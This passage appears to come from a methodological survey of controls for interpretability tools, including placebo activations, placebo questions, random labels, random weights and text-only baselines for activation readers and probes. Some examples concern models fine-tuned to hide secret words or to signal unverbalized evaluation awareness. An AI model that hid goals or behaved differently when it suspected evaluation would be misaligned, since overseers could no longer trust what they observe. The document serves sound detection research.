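The differences in accuracy were well within what chance would produce. The placebo produced about two-thirds of the rise in confidence, and Lukassen and colleagues conclude that an explanation raised confidence regardless of its content. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the placebo's effect on confidence narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Researchers can still apply the design directly to activation readers. A researcher who finds a reader's descriptions detailed and convincing can check whether they are just as detailed and convincing when the activations come from other texts.

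Matching prompts in topic, length and format makes the comparison stricter, provided that the placebo activation really lacks the information. Bersia and Gaintseva's control may not have met this condition. They fine-tuned 20 copies of a model, each to hide one of five secret words, and recorded activations while the copies answered requests unrelated to the word. A simple classifier could still identify the hidden word from these activations almost perfectly. The researchers caution that the classifier may have learned to recognise individual copies. But the activations could well retain some information about the word, so a reader that names it may be working correctly. Injury had the same fault as a control outcome in flu vaccine studies, because the vaccine might prevent some injuries.

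### A placebo for the target model

Another way to remove a secret is to run the same prompt through a model that never learned it, such as the original model before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also changes activations in ways unrelated to the secret, and a reader might respond to those changes.

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, dealt with this by giving a second model placebo training. They fine-tuned one copy of a small model on harmful medical advice that played down symptoms, and another copy, with identical settings, on correct medical advice. They then counted how often each model told the user to seek urgent care on 93 prompts that described urgent situations.

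The original model did so 29.0% of the time, the harmfully trained one 10.8%, and the placebo-trained one 36.6%. The harmful training lowered the rate by 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 29.0). The 7.5-point rise after placebo training was not significant (95% confidence interval −4.3 to 18.3). So training on medical conversations in general can't explain the fall.

The gap between the two trained models is 25.8 points, larger than the fall from the original model. Correct medical advice may itself teach a model to recommend urgent care, so it is not an inert control. The gap is therefore the difference between bad training and good training, much like the result of a drug trial that compares two active drugs.

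For a reader that looks for secret words, the equivalent placebo is a model trained the same way to hide a different word. If the reader outputs "moon" as often for a model that hides "ship" as for one that hides "moon", that output is not evidence of which word either model hides.

### Placebo questions

For a placebo question, the experimenter keeps the real activation but asks the reader something whose answer the activation can't contain. The reader's other sources of answers affect this question the same way they affect the real one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the same logic to algorithms that make predictions about people. It picks something the algorithm should not be able to predict and treats success at predicting it as evidence against the algorithm.

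The order of a language model's computation can guarantee the first condition, as time does in the studies of air pollution. An activation at the tenth token can't depend on a name that the experimenter picks at random and inserts at the thirtieth. If a reader gives that name more often than chance, it must have got the information from something other than the activation, such as the question prompt.

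The second condition takes more thought. Suppose the real question is "Does the model suspect that it is being tested?" and we worry that it suggests its own answer. "Does the model suspect that the user is a retired dentist?" is a reasonable placebo if nothing in the texts supports it, because it is about as leading as the real question. "What is the capital of France?" would be useless because it doesn't suggest any answer about the model.

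If a reader may be scoring well because it tends to answer "yes", the placebo questions need the same share of true "yes" answers as the real ones. When most of the real answers are "yes", an evenly balanced set of placebos would hide most of the boost that this tendency gives the reader's score. A large set of placebo questions could also supply the null distribution that empirical calibration requires.

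The experimenter can instead keep the question and grade the reader against answers that differ from what the target model was taught. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on biographical details shuffled between people, then marked the reader's answers against the original details. The reader gave the original country 94% of the time. The target model had learned different countries, so the reader must have supplied the original ones from its own knowledge.

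Placebo questions for language models are most developed in simulated surveys. Researchers sometimes ask a model to play many survey respondents, each described in a line or two, and then compare how the respondents react to two versions of a product. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that although this looks like a randomised trial, it behaves like an observational study because the model fills in whatever the description leaves out. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. The model may play him as a serious athlete if the coach is technical, and as someone less active if the coach speaks generally. The two coaches then have different clients, even though the descriptions were identical.

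Lin and colleagues test for this by asking the simulated respondents about stable traits, such as race, that a conversation with a coach can't change. These traits serve as negative-control outcomes, so they must also be sensitive to the unstated characteristics that drift. The measure of drift is the total variation distance (TVD), which compares how often each answer z occurs under the two versions of the product:

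TVD = ½ · Σ |P(z | version 1) − P(z | version 2)|

If 60% of respondents claim to own a dog after talking to one coach and 45% after talking to the other, the TVD is ½ · (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. Even without drift, small samples usually differ a little, so the TVD would rarely be exactly 0. With 100 respondents per coach and a trait that half of them have, chance alone produces a TVD of about 0.06 on average.

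Lin and colleagues report drift in several major families of models. Adding details relevant to the experiment to the descriptions reduced the bias, but less relevant details helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse. They also warn that a trait only weakly related to the hidden characteristics will make the bias look smaller than it is. A placebo question will similarly understate an activation reader's bias if the reader has no particular tendency to get it right or wrong.

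For an activation reader, the two versions could be two wordings of the instructions before a placebo question. The activation is the same under both, so any difference in the answers comes from the wording.

### Question wording and the order of options

The wording of the question needs its own control because small changes can have very large effects. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) asked a reader which answer a model was about to give, at a point where the activations should have made this clear. On the same 16 sets of activations, the reader was correct 2 times when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", 7 times when asked "What is the model recommending?", and 11 times when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" The paper concludes that a reader's failure means little unless the same wording has succeeded on a case with a known answer.

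The success with the third wording is also doubtful. That wording offers two options, and random guessing would get 11 or more out of 16 right about one time in ten. The 16 cases all come from the group labelled "walk", and "walk" comes first in the question, so a preference for the first option would raise the score even if the tool read nothing from the activations.

Reversing the options is an easy way to test for such a preference. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) applied this control to vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its choices. Compared with random vectors of the same length, these vectors had an average standardised effect of 4.94 with the options in their original order and about zero with the order reversed. Their effect therefore depended on how the options were presented.

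Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, included the reversal in a test of an activation oracle. They fine-tuned a model to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognised that someone was evaluating it, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They used the sign to label each prompt. They then took activations from before the sign appeared and asked the oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They asked this with the two options in both orders, with and without an instruction to answer in one word, and at three layers.

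The score was the difference between the reader's preferences for the two answers, either with the answers in one order or averaged over both orders. This gave 18 ways to score the reader. Averaging cancels a constant bias toward the first option, because that bias favours "evaluation" in one order and "deployment" in the other.

Donnelly and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the sign gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The best of the 18 methods, a forced choice with "deployment" first, had a median AUC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts. As a placebo for the reader's training, they switched off the fine-tuned weights and gave the base model the same activations and questions. With the same scoring method, the base model had an AUC of 0.362.

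The gap of 0.27 is misleading, partly because Donnelly and colleagues had picked the method that suited the trained reader best. When they let the base model use its own best method out of the 18, it reached 0.580, and the gap shrank to 0.05. The base model's original AUC of 0.362 is also well below 0.5, which means that its scores separate the cases but in the wrong direction. Flipping its answers would give 0.638, slightly better than the trained reader. An auditor would need a reader that gets the direction right unaided, as the trained one does. But the result gives little reason to think that training helped it find information that the base model missed.

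### A worked example

Suppose a researcher records 200 activations and asks a reader the same question about each one: "Does the model think that the user is a beginner?" The true answer is "yes" for 140 of them (70%). The reader answers "yes" for 180 (90%), and its answers are correct for 144 of the 200 (72%).

The researcher then shuffles the activations. The reader still says "yes" 90% of the time, but its answers no longer have any connection to the items. It is right when the truth is "yes" and it says "yes", or when the truth is "no" and it says "no":

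0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

So the reader should get about 132 of 200 right on the shuffled activations, and in this example it gets exactly 132. Its 72% on the real activations should be compared with 66%, not 50%. Always saying "yes" would get 140 right, more than the reader gets on the shuffled activations, because a "no" placed at random is usually wrong.

The same 200 items appear in both conditions, so the researcher can compare them pair by pair with McNemar's test. Items that are right both times or wrong both times say nothing about the difference. Of the rest, 24 are right only with the real activation and 12 only with the shuffled one. If the real activations didn't help, the 36 items should split about evenly. The test statistic is

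z = (24 − 12) / √(24 + 12) = 2.0

which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.046. This relies on an approximation, and the exact calculation gives 0.065. A researcher who had not chosen between the two versions in advance could report whichever result looked better.

McNemar's test has a further weakness here, in that it relies on a single shuffle. Shuffled scores vary by about four points either way, so another shuffle might have scored 128 or 136. A permutation test uses many shuffles and counts how often chance does as well as the real pairing:

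p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least 144) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Because the question is the same for every item, the researcher can randomly reassign the reader's 180 "yes" and 20 "no" answers among the items without running it again. About 3 shuffles in 1,000 reach a score of 144, so with 999 shuffles the p-value would be about 0.004. This is much stronger evidence than McNemar's test gave, because the result no longer depends on a single shuffle. If each item had its own question, the researcher would have to rerun the reader on every new pairing.

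The number of label shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which trained probes at 32 stages of a model's training, used 20 random label shuffles for each comparison. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result had to beat all 20 shuffles to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

Finally, the researcher gives the 200 texts and the question to a model that receives no activations, and it scores 146. Shuffling the injected vectors lowered the reader's score, so the reader did use them. But the text-only model did slightly better than the reader, so there is no evidence here that the vectors supplied more than the text. Both results are compatible with a reader that partly reconstructs each text and answers from the reconstruction.

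### How much one answer is worth

A test over 200 items tells a researcher whether the reader works better than a placebo. An auditor with a single answer needs to know how far to believe it. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(answer | state present) / P(answer | state absent)

By Bayes' rule, the answer multiplies the odds that the state is present by this ratio. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that the denominator matters most when the output comes from generative AI. Such systems readily produce convincing results whether or not the thing they claim to show is there. A negative control measures how often they do so when the target is absent. Without that measurement, a high rate of convincing results when the target is present is weak evidence.

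In the invented example, the reader outputs "yes" for 132 of the 140 users whom the model represents as beginners, and for 48 of the other 60. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is 0.943 / 0.80 = 1.18, which raises the probability that the model represents the user as a beginner from 70% to 73%. A "no" is more informative, because the reader outputs it for 20% of the other users but only 5.7% of the beginners. This gives a likelihood ratio of 3.5 in favour of "not a beginner" and raises the probability of that from 30% to 60%. The reader's overall accuracy of 72% doesn't show this difference between the two answers.

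Two experiments with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations without being asked a question, provide real rates of this kind. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to twelve models that each hid the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions contained a model's own secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, and another model's secret word at no more than 2.8%. The word is therefore at least five times as likely to appear at a given position if the model hides it. Positions in the same text are related, so an auditor who finds the word at two of them can't multiply five by five.

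The other experiment shows how a common word can lose almost all of its value as evidence. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) described the differences between fine-tuned models and their originals, and counted how often each secret word appeared in descriptions of models that hid a different word. Most words seldom appeared, but for one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of these descriptions. Even if "book" appeared in every description of the model that did hide it, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. The high success rate on "book" came largely from the system's tendency to produce that word anyway.

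Selection raises the bottom half of the fraction further. If each attempt has a probability γ of looking convincing when the state is absent, and the researcher makes m independent attempts and reports the best, the probability becomes

1 − (1 − γ)ᵐ

With illustrative values from Kamitani and Shirakawa, a γ of 2% grows to 33% after 20 attempts. For an activation reader, the attempts may be different question wordings, layers or token positions. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore recommend running the whole analysis on the negative control, including the rule for choosing what to report. A researcher who tries 20 wordings on the real activations and keeps the best result should do the same on the shuffled activations. Researchers can also choose the wording on separate data. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two question prompts for each test and chose between them on validation prompts, so the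 choice did not depend on the final results.

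## Control tasks and random baselines for probes and learned features

Researchers were asking where a tool's correct answers come from well before they used language models to read activations. Their usual tool was the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum. A multilayer probe first passes the numbers through one or more layers of intermediate units, so it can learn more complicated rules. When a probe could predict from an activation whether a word was a noun or a verb, researchers often concluded that the model represented parts of speech.

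But the probe may have learned the grammar itself rather than reading it from the activation. Most English words are usually used as one part of speech, so a probe that recognises the word "table" in an activation only has to learn that "table" is a noun. Similarly, a model that reads activations can recover "Marie Curie" from an activation and supply her birthplace, Warsaw, from its own weights.

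### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In their real task, the probe assigns one of 45 parts of speech to each word in a standard collection of English sentences. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Table" might always count as a preposition and "quickly" as a plural noun. The tags follow no rule, so the probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

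selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

An epidemiologist would call the control task a negative-control outcome. It uses the same activations as the real task, but its tags are random, so knowledge of grammar can't help to predict them. The probe's capacity to memorise raises its score on both tasks.

Hewitt and Liang tried several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

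| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real grammar and by 21.6 points on random tags, so its extra power went almost entirely into memorising. Cutting it down to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. A harder task was to identify which other word in the sentence each word depends on. There, a multilayer probe did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%).

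Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did, so the probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. These accuracies alone suggest that training achieved very little, but selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and only 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the second layer makes words harder to identify, so a probe that still gets the grammar right must be using something other than word identity.

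Later work designs the random labels to test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations will succeed in activation patching, where researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. Activations from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels scored higher than this control by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they detected something besides position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a task with two possible answers, its control probes had between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while the real probes had at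 least 99.97%.

### Information and description length

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should not try to stop a probe from learning the task. They define the goal of probing as measuring mutual information, which is how much an activation R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

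H(T) is the uncertainty in bits before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. We can't calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy (its average surprisal on the correct labels) can't be lower than H(T | R) in the long run. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower limit on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. A weak probe chosen for its selectivity will miss some of the information.

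They also object to the control task. The best way to solve it is to look up each word's tag in the training data and guess the most common tag for new words. Rewarding selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues would rather keep the real labels and remove part of the activation. Their control function c replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word, not on its sentence. The gain is the information that this step removes:

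gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Uncertainty about an English word's part of speech starts at 3.61 bits. It falls to 0.39 bits with fixed word vectors and to 0.23 bits with activations from the language model BERT. BERT's gain over the word vectors is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than the word vectors in only five of the eleven languages tested. A true gain can't be negative, so the negative estimates for the other six languages mean that the probes, trained on limited data, had not learned all the available information.

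A model computes its activations from a sentence by a fixed rule, so the activations can't contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about language and nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the useful question is how easily someone can extract the information, but they don't offer a way to measure this.

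This result also applies to activation readers. Whenever the text determines the answer to a question, the activations can determine it too, even if the model never computed the answer. The result does not cover facts that differ between models given the same text, such as the secret word in the Taboo experiments.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure of ease. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. One method, the online code, works like this:

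1. Alice sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the data without compression.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits for 0.9.
4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

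The total number of bits is the description length. It is short if the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples. Random tags take many more bits, because the probe has to see each word before it can predict that word's tag.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Description length, real / control (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (no context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
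| First | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones, but it needed far more data to reach that accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Description length identified the real task in all ten, while accuracy failed to do so in eight.

Description length also separates trained models from untrained ones, though less reliably. Probes for parts of speech reached 97.8% accuracy on a trained ELMo layer and 95.7% on a randomised one, with description lengths of 192,000 and 294,000 bits respectively. But on a task that involved identifying which words refer to the same thing, a second method of calculating description length gave a slightly shorter code for the randomised second layer than for the trained one.

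Control tasks are harder to interpret when the probe is itself a language model, as an activation reader is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as a probe and found that it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. An activation that identifies the word gives the probe half of what it needs to predict a random tag, and the paper traces the problem to the assumption that the activation contributes nothing.

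Random labels would also miss much of what makes activation readers suspect, because they measure how much a probe can memorise during its own training. An activation reader can already state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw before it is trained to read activations, and random labels will not reveal what it learned earlier.

### Random weights

Another control keeps the labels and randomises the model's weights. If a method gives the same results on a network that has learned nothing, those results can't be evidence of what a trained network has learned.

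In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradients and GradCAM produced different maps once the weights were random. Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same map even when the whole network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. The researchers also trained classifiers on shuffled labels, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

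Some failures could not be detected by eye. In maps made with a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the correlation between the signed values in the original and new maps had dropped to zero almost immediately.

Failing the test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the pictures. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and the networks were trained to recognise different ones. With a picture of a single bird, a method may fail simply because there is little else to highlight.

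*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. It runs the same analysis on the trained model and on 100 copies with random weights. The p-value is calculated from the number of random copies that do at least as well as the trained model, as in a permutation test, where the random copies would be shuffled versions of the data. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparently meaningful brain activity.

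Probes on BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they significantly beat probes on copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Probes on the word vectors of a small model, Pythia-160m, already explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing the vectors through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%, and the final layers of the trained model did clearly better.

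Probes succeed on random networks because these networks still turn a word such as "awful" into a consistent pattern of numbers, which their layers scramble but don't destroy. Comparing a probe with guessing therefore credits the model with information that was already in the text. Comparing it with probes on random networks removes most of that credit. The paper stresses that a layer may contain the information even if it fails this test, and that what the test measures depends on which parts are randomised. Keeping the word vectors and randomising only the later layers, as in the experiment with places, tests what those layers add.

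Methods that intervene on a network can be tested the same way. Distributed alignment search looks for the part of a network's activations that plays the role of a variable in some hypothesised algorithm. It swaps that part between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* reports a score of 0.952 on a trained BERT model and at most 0.393 on a random one, where chance is 0.5.

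The post also randomised BERT in stages, from the top down. The score was 0.947 with only the final classifier random, 0.682 with the top layer random as well, and 0.350 with the top five layers random. The method therefore depends on what the network has learned, but it might still fit any algorithm to a trained network. To test this, the post kept the trained network and shuffled the predicted outputs. The method scored 0.507, so it could not fit arbitrary predictions.

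### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

A probe looks for a label that a researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder finds its own features, by rewriting each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that computes the amounts z, nearly all of which are zero, and a decoder that stores the directions d. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few directions. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will stand for one concept, such as legal language. To score a feature automatically, they use a language model to describe it from the texts that activate it most, then check whether the description predicts where else the feature is active.

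In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in smaller ones. But the scores fell to near chance when they gave the model a new random vector for every occurrence of every word, so the metric can detect a complete lack of structure.

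In random models, features tended to respond to one token or a handful of tokens at every depth, while in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range. A description such as "active on the word 'bank'" can be accurate for a feature in a random network, but it describes the input text, which reached that layer without any learned computation.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations built from known directions, so they could check how many directions each one recovered. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 possible directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them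 the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the others recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

Explained variance is the same measure as the FVE used for natural language autoencoders, which score 0.6 to 0.8. The 7% to 9% figure doesn't apply to those autoencoders, because these artificial activations are much simpler than real ones and a written description is not a list of directions. But a reconstruction score of 0.6 to 0.8 doesn't guarantee that the parts of an explanation are right.

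Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly randomised versions on real activations, where the true features are unknown. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder fixed at random values. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, could adjust its directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

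The soft-frozen version nearly matched full training, scoring 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance and 0.88 against 0.90 on automatic description. It also did about as well at targeted edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says is spoken there. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

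This evidence is weaker than the phrase "random baseline" implies. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to change (1 − 0.8²), so the baseline that came closest to full training could still learn a lot. The versions with fully random parts did worse, explaining only 58% and 60% of the variance. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features got a description score above 0.7. The random decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on edits, compared with about 0.73 for full training.

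Features with fully random decoder directions matched fully trained ones on one measure, the accuracy of the single feature that best predicts a concept such as sentiment. Accuracy was 70% in both cases. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

### Random and size-matched interventions

Researchers also use random controls when they change activations and observe the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) ran a small model on arithmetic word problems with and without step-by-step reasoning. They copied the outputs of selected components from the run with reasoning into the run without it, which moved the model's answers towards those it gives when it reasons. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect in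 the same direction, and random activations did not have this effect.

If random activations had been the only control, the results would have suggested that the copied activations carried the solution to the problem. The control with activations from other problems shows that part of the effect does not depend on the particular problem and may come from a general signal that reasoning has taken place.

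Ablation raises a related problem. To find out what a component does, researchers remove its output, usually by replacing it with its average, and measure the damage. But any disturbance of that size at that point might do as much harm. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separate the two explanations in models that classify images. If x is a component's output and x̄ its average, ablation adds the difference

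Δ = x̄ − x

to the model's computation. Their control adds the same numbers in a scrambled order. The disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer has any relation to what the component computed. If the real ablation does more damage, the extra damage comes from losing the component's content.

In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating a component lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and a scrambled ablation lowered it by about as much. The 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points, within the 0.10-point margin that Kousar and Zia had set before the main runs. In another model, DeiT-Small, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than scrambled ones, so the test can detect an effect of content when there is one.

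MambaVision's components do carry information, despite the near-zero result. When Kousar and Zia removed all the components of one type together, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the individual effects, far more than scrambled disturbances caused. Other components had apparently compensated when only one was removed.

A more realistic random baseline is not always better. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a covariance-matched baseline that stopped working. The test was meant to show whether certain directions, such as one linked to refusing requests, lay within a small set of directions related to morality. It scores how much of a direction falls within that set, from 0 to 1, and compares the score with those of random vectors drawn with the same covariance as real activations. A direction counts as lying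 within the set only if it scores higher than 95% of the random vectors.

On Qwen2.5-7B, this cut-off rose to 0.92, so almost nothing could pass. The cause was a single position in the vector that held 59% of the variance. Random vectors with matching covariance all had large values there, so they pointed in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. The 95th percentile of absolute cosine similarity between pairs was 0.995. Llama 3.1 8B had a milder version of the problem, with 32% of the variance in one position. In OLMo-3, where no position held more than 1.4%, the baseline worked normally.

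To stop one position from dominating, Reblitz-Richardson divides each position by its standard deviation before measuring anything. Anyone who builds placebo inputs for a reader should do the same. In a model like Qwen, a placebo can have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the real activation merely because both are large in one position, even if they match poorly in the rest.

### What each control rules out

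| What the control randomises | Explanation it can exclude | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, with one random tag per word | The probe memorised words | The probe brought knowledge from earlier training |
| Labels, shuffled within a position | The probe detected only position | Some other property of the text predicts the label |
| Weights of the target model | The input and the network's architecture were enough | The model contains the information but doesn't use it |
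| Directions in a sparse autoencoder | Any large set of directions would do as well | The features play no part in the model's output |
| Order of the numbers in an ablation | Any disturbance of that size does the same damage | Other components hide the effect |
| Input, replaced by a random vector | The answer doesn't depend on the activation | The reader inverted the text, or the random vector disrupted it |
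| Input, replaced by another prompt's activation | Any real activation would do | The reader inverted the text |

Text inversion survives both of the controls on a reader's input. Suppose that a reader does nothing but reconstruct the text and answer from it. It gets 200 activations and has to say whether the target model takes the user for a beginner, which is true for half of them. It reconstructs the text well enough 90% of the time, and its answer is then right in 85% of cases. Otherwise it guesses. Its score is

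0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.815

Given a random vector, the reader has no text to reconstruct, so it guesses and scores about 50%. Given an activation from an unrelated prompt, it reconstructs the wrong text and again scores about 50%. The drop of more than 30 points is real and would easily be statistically significant, even though this reader used only information contained in the text. A random vector removes both the text and the model's state, so the drop doesn't show which of them the reader needed.

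Randomising the target model's weights could be more informative if the researcher trains a second reader on activations from the randomised copy. That copy has no learned representation of its user, so any success must come from the text and from what the reader learned in training. If the second reader scored 80%, there would be little reason to attribute the original reader's 81.5% to the target model's state. Training a second reader is essential, since the original might fail on the copy's activations simply because they differ from those it was trained on. A low score from the second reader would still be ambiguous, because random layers may preserve the text less well than trained ones.

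## Comparing the reader with a text-only baseline

Placebo inputs can't show whether a reader is only reconstructing the input text from the activation (text inversion) or learning something more from it. An experimenter can instead give an ordinary language model the target model's input text and the same question, without the activation. If this baseline scores as well as the reader, the task can be done from the text alone.

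A companion test also removes the text. The reader gets its usual question prompt with nothing injected, so any correct answer must come from the question's wording or the reader's training.

### Currencies, athletes and stars

Li and colleagues ran the text-only comparison on feature extraction, a task that earlier papers had used to show that readers work. Each item links a subject to an object, such as the United States to the dollar. The target model reads a snippet that mentions the subject. The reader gets activations but not the snippet, and has to name the object. For example, one snippet mentions paella and the Balearic Islands, and the right answer is Spain. An answer counts as correct if the object appears in its first 20 tokens.

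They tested the trained reader of Pan and colleagues, which received activations from every token of the snippet, and Patchscopes, which received only one activation. Patchscopes had more lenient marking. Li and colleagues injected its activation at each of the reader's layers in turn, and gave credit if any of the resulting outputs contained the answer. The text-only baseline was the same language model with the snippet and the question in its prompt. These are the scores with Llama 3.1 8B:

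| | Items | Trained reader | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country of a food | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position of an athlete | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport of an athlete | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Maker of a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

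With another model, Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.61 for the trained reader, 0.27 for Patchscopes and 0.68 for text alone.

The tie on Llama 3 depends on an average that gives 36 foods the same weight as 1,344 athletes. If every item counts equally, the trained reader leads by about 0.71 to 0.66, because it did significantly better in both athlete categories. On Ministral the text-only model stays ahead, by 0.69 to 0.66. The reader may lead on athletes simply because ordinary chat models tend to write long answers, and an answer that reaches the point after 20 tokens gets no credit. Li and colleagues acknowledge this handicap in their next experiment.

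The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran their released code as one sequence of jobs instead of in parallel on separate processors, the average Patchscopes score on Llama 3 rose from 0.38 to 0.49. That is still below the text-only score, but the 0.11 change is larger than many of the differences that papers report between methods.

### Rebuilding the text and answering from it

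The text-only baseline shows that the text is enough to answer the questions. It doesn't show that a reader could get the text, since the reader only receives activations. Li and colleagues tested this separately:

1. They trained an inverter, a model that takes layer-15 activations and writes out the text that produced them, on 8.8 million passages.
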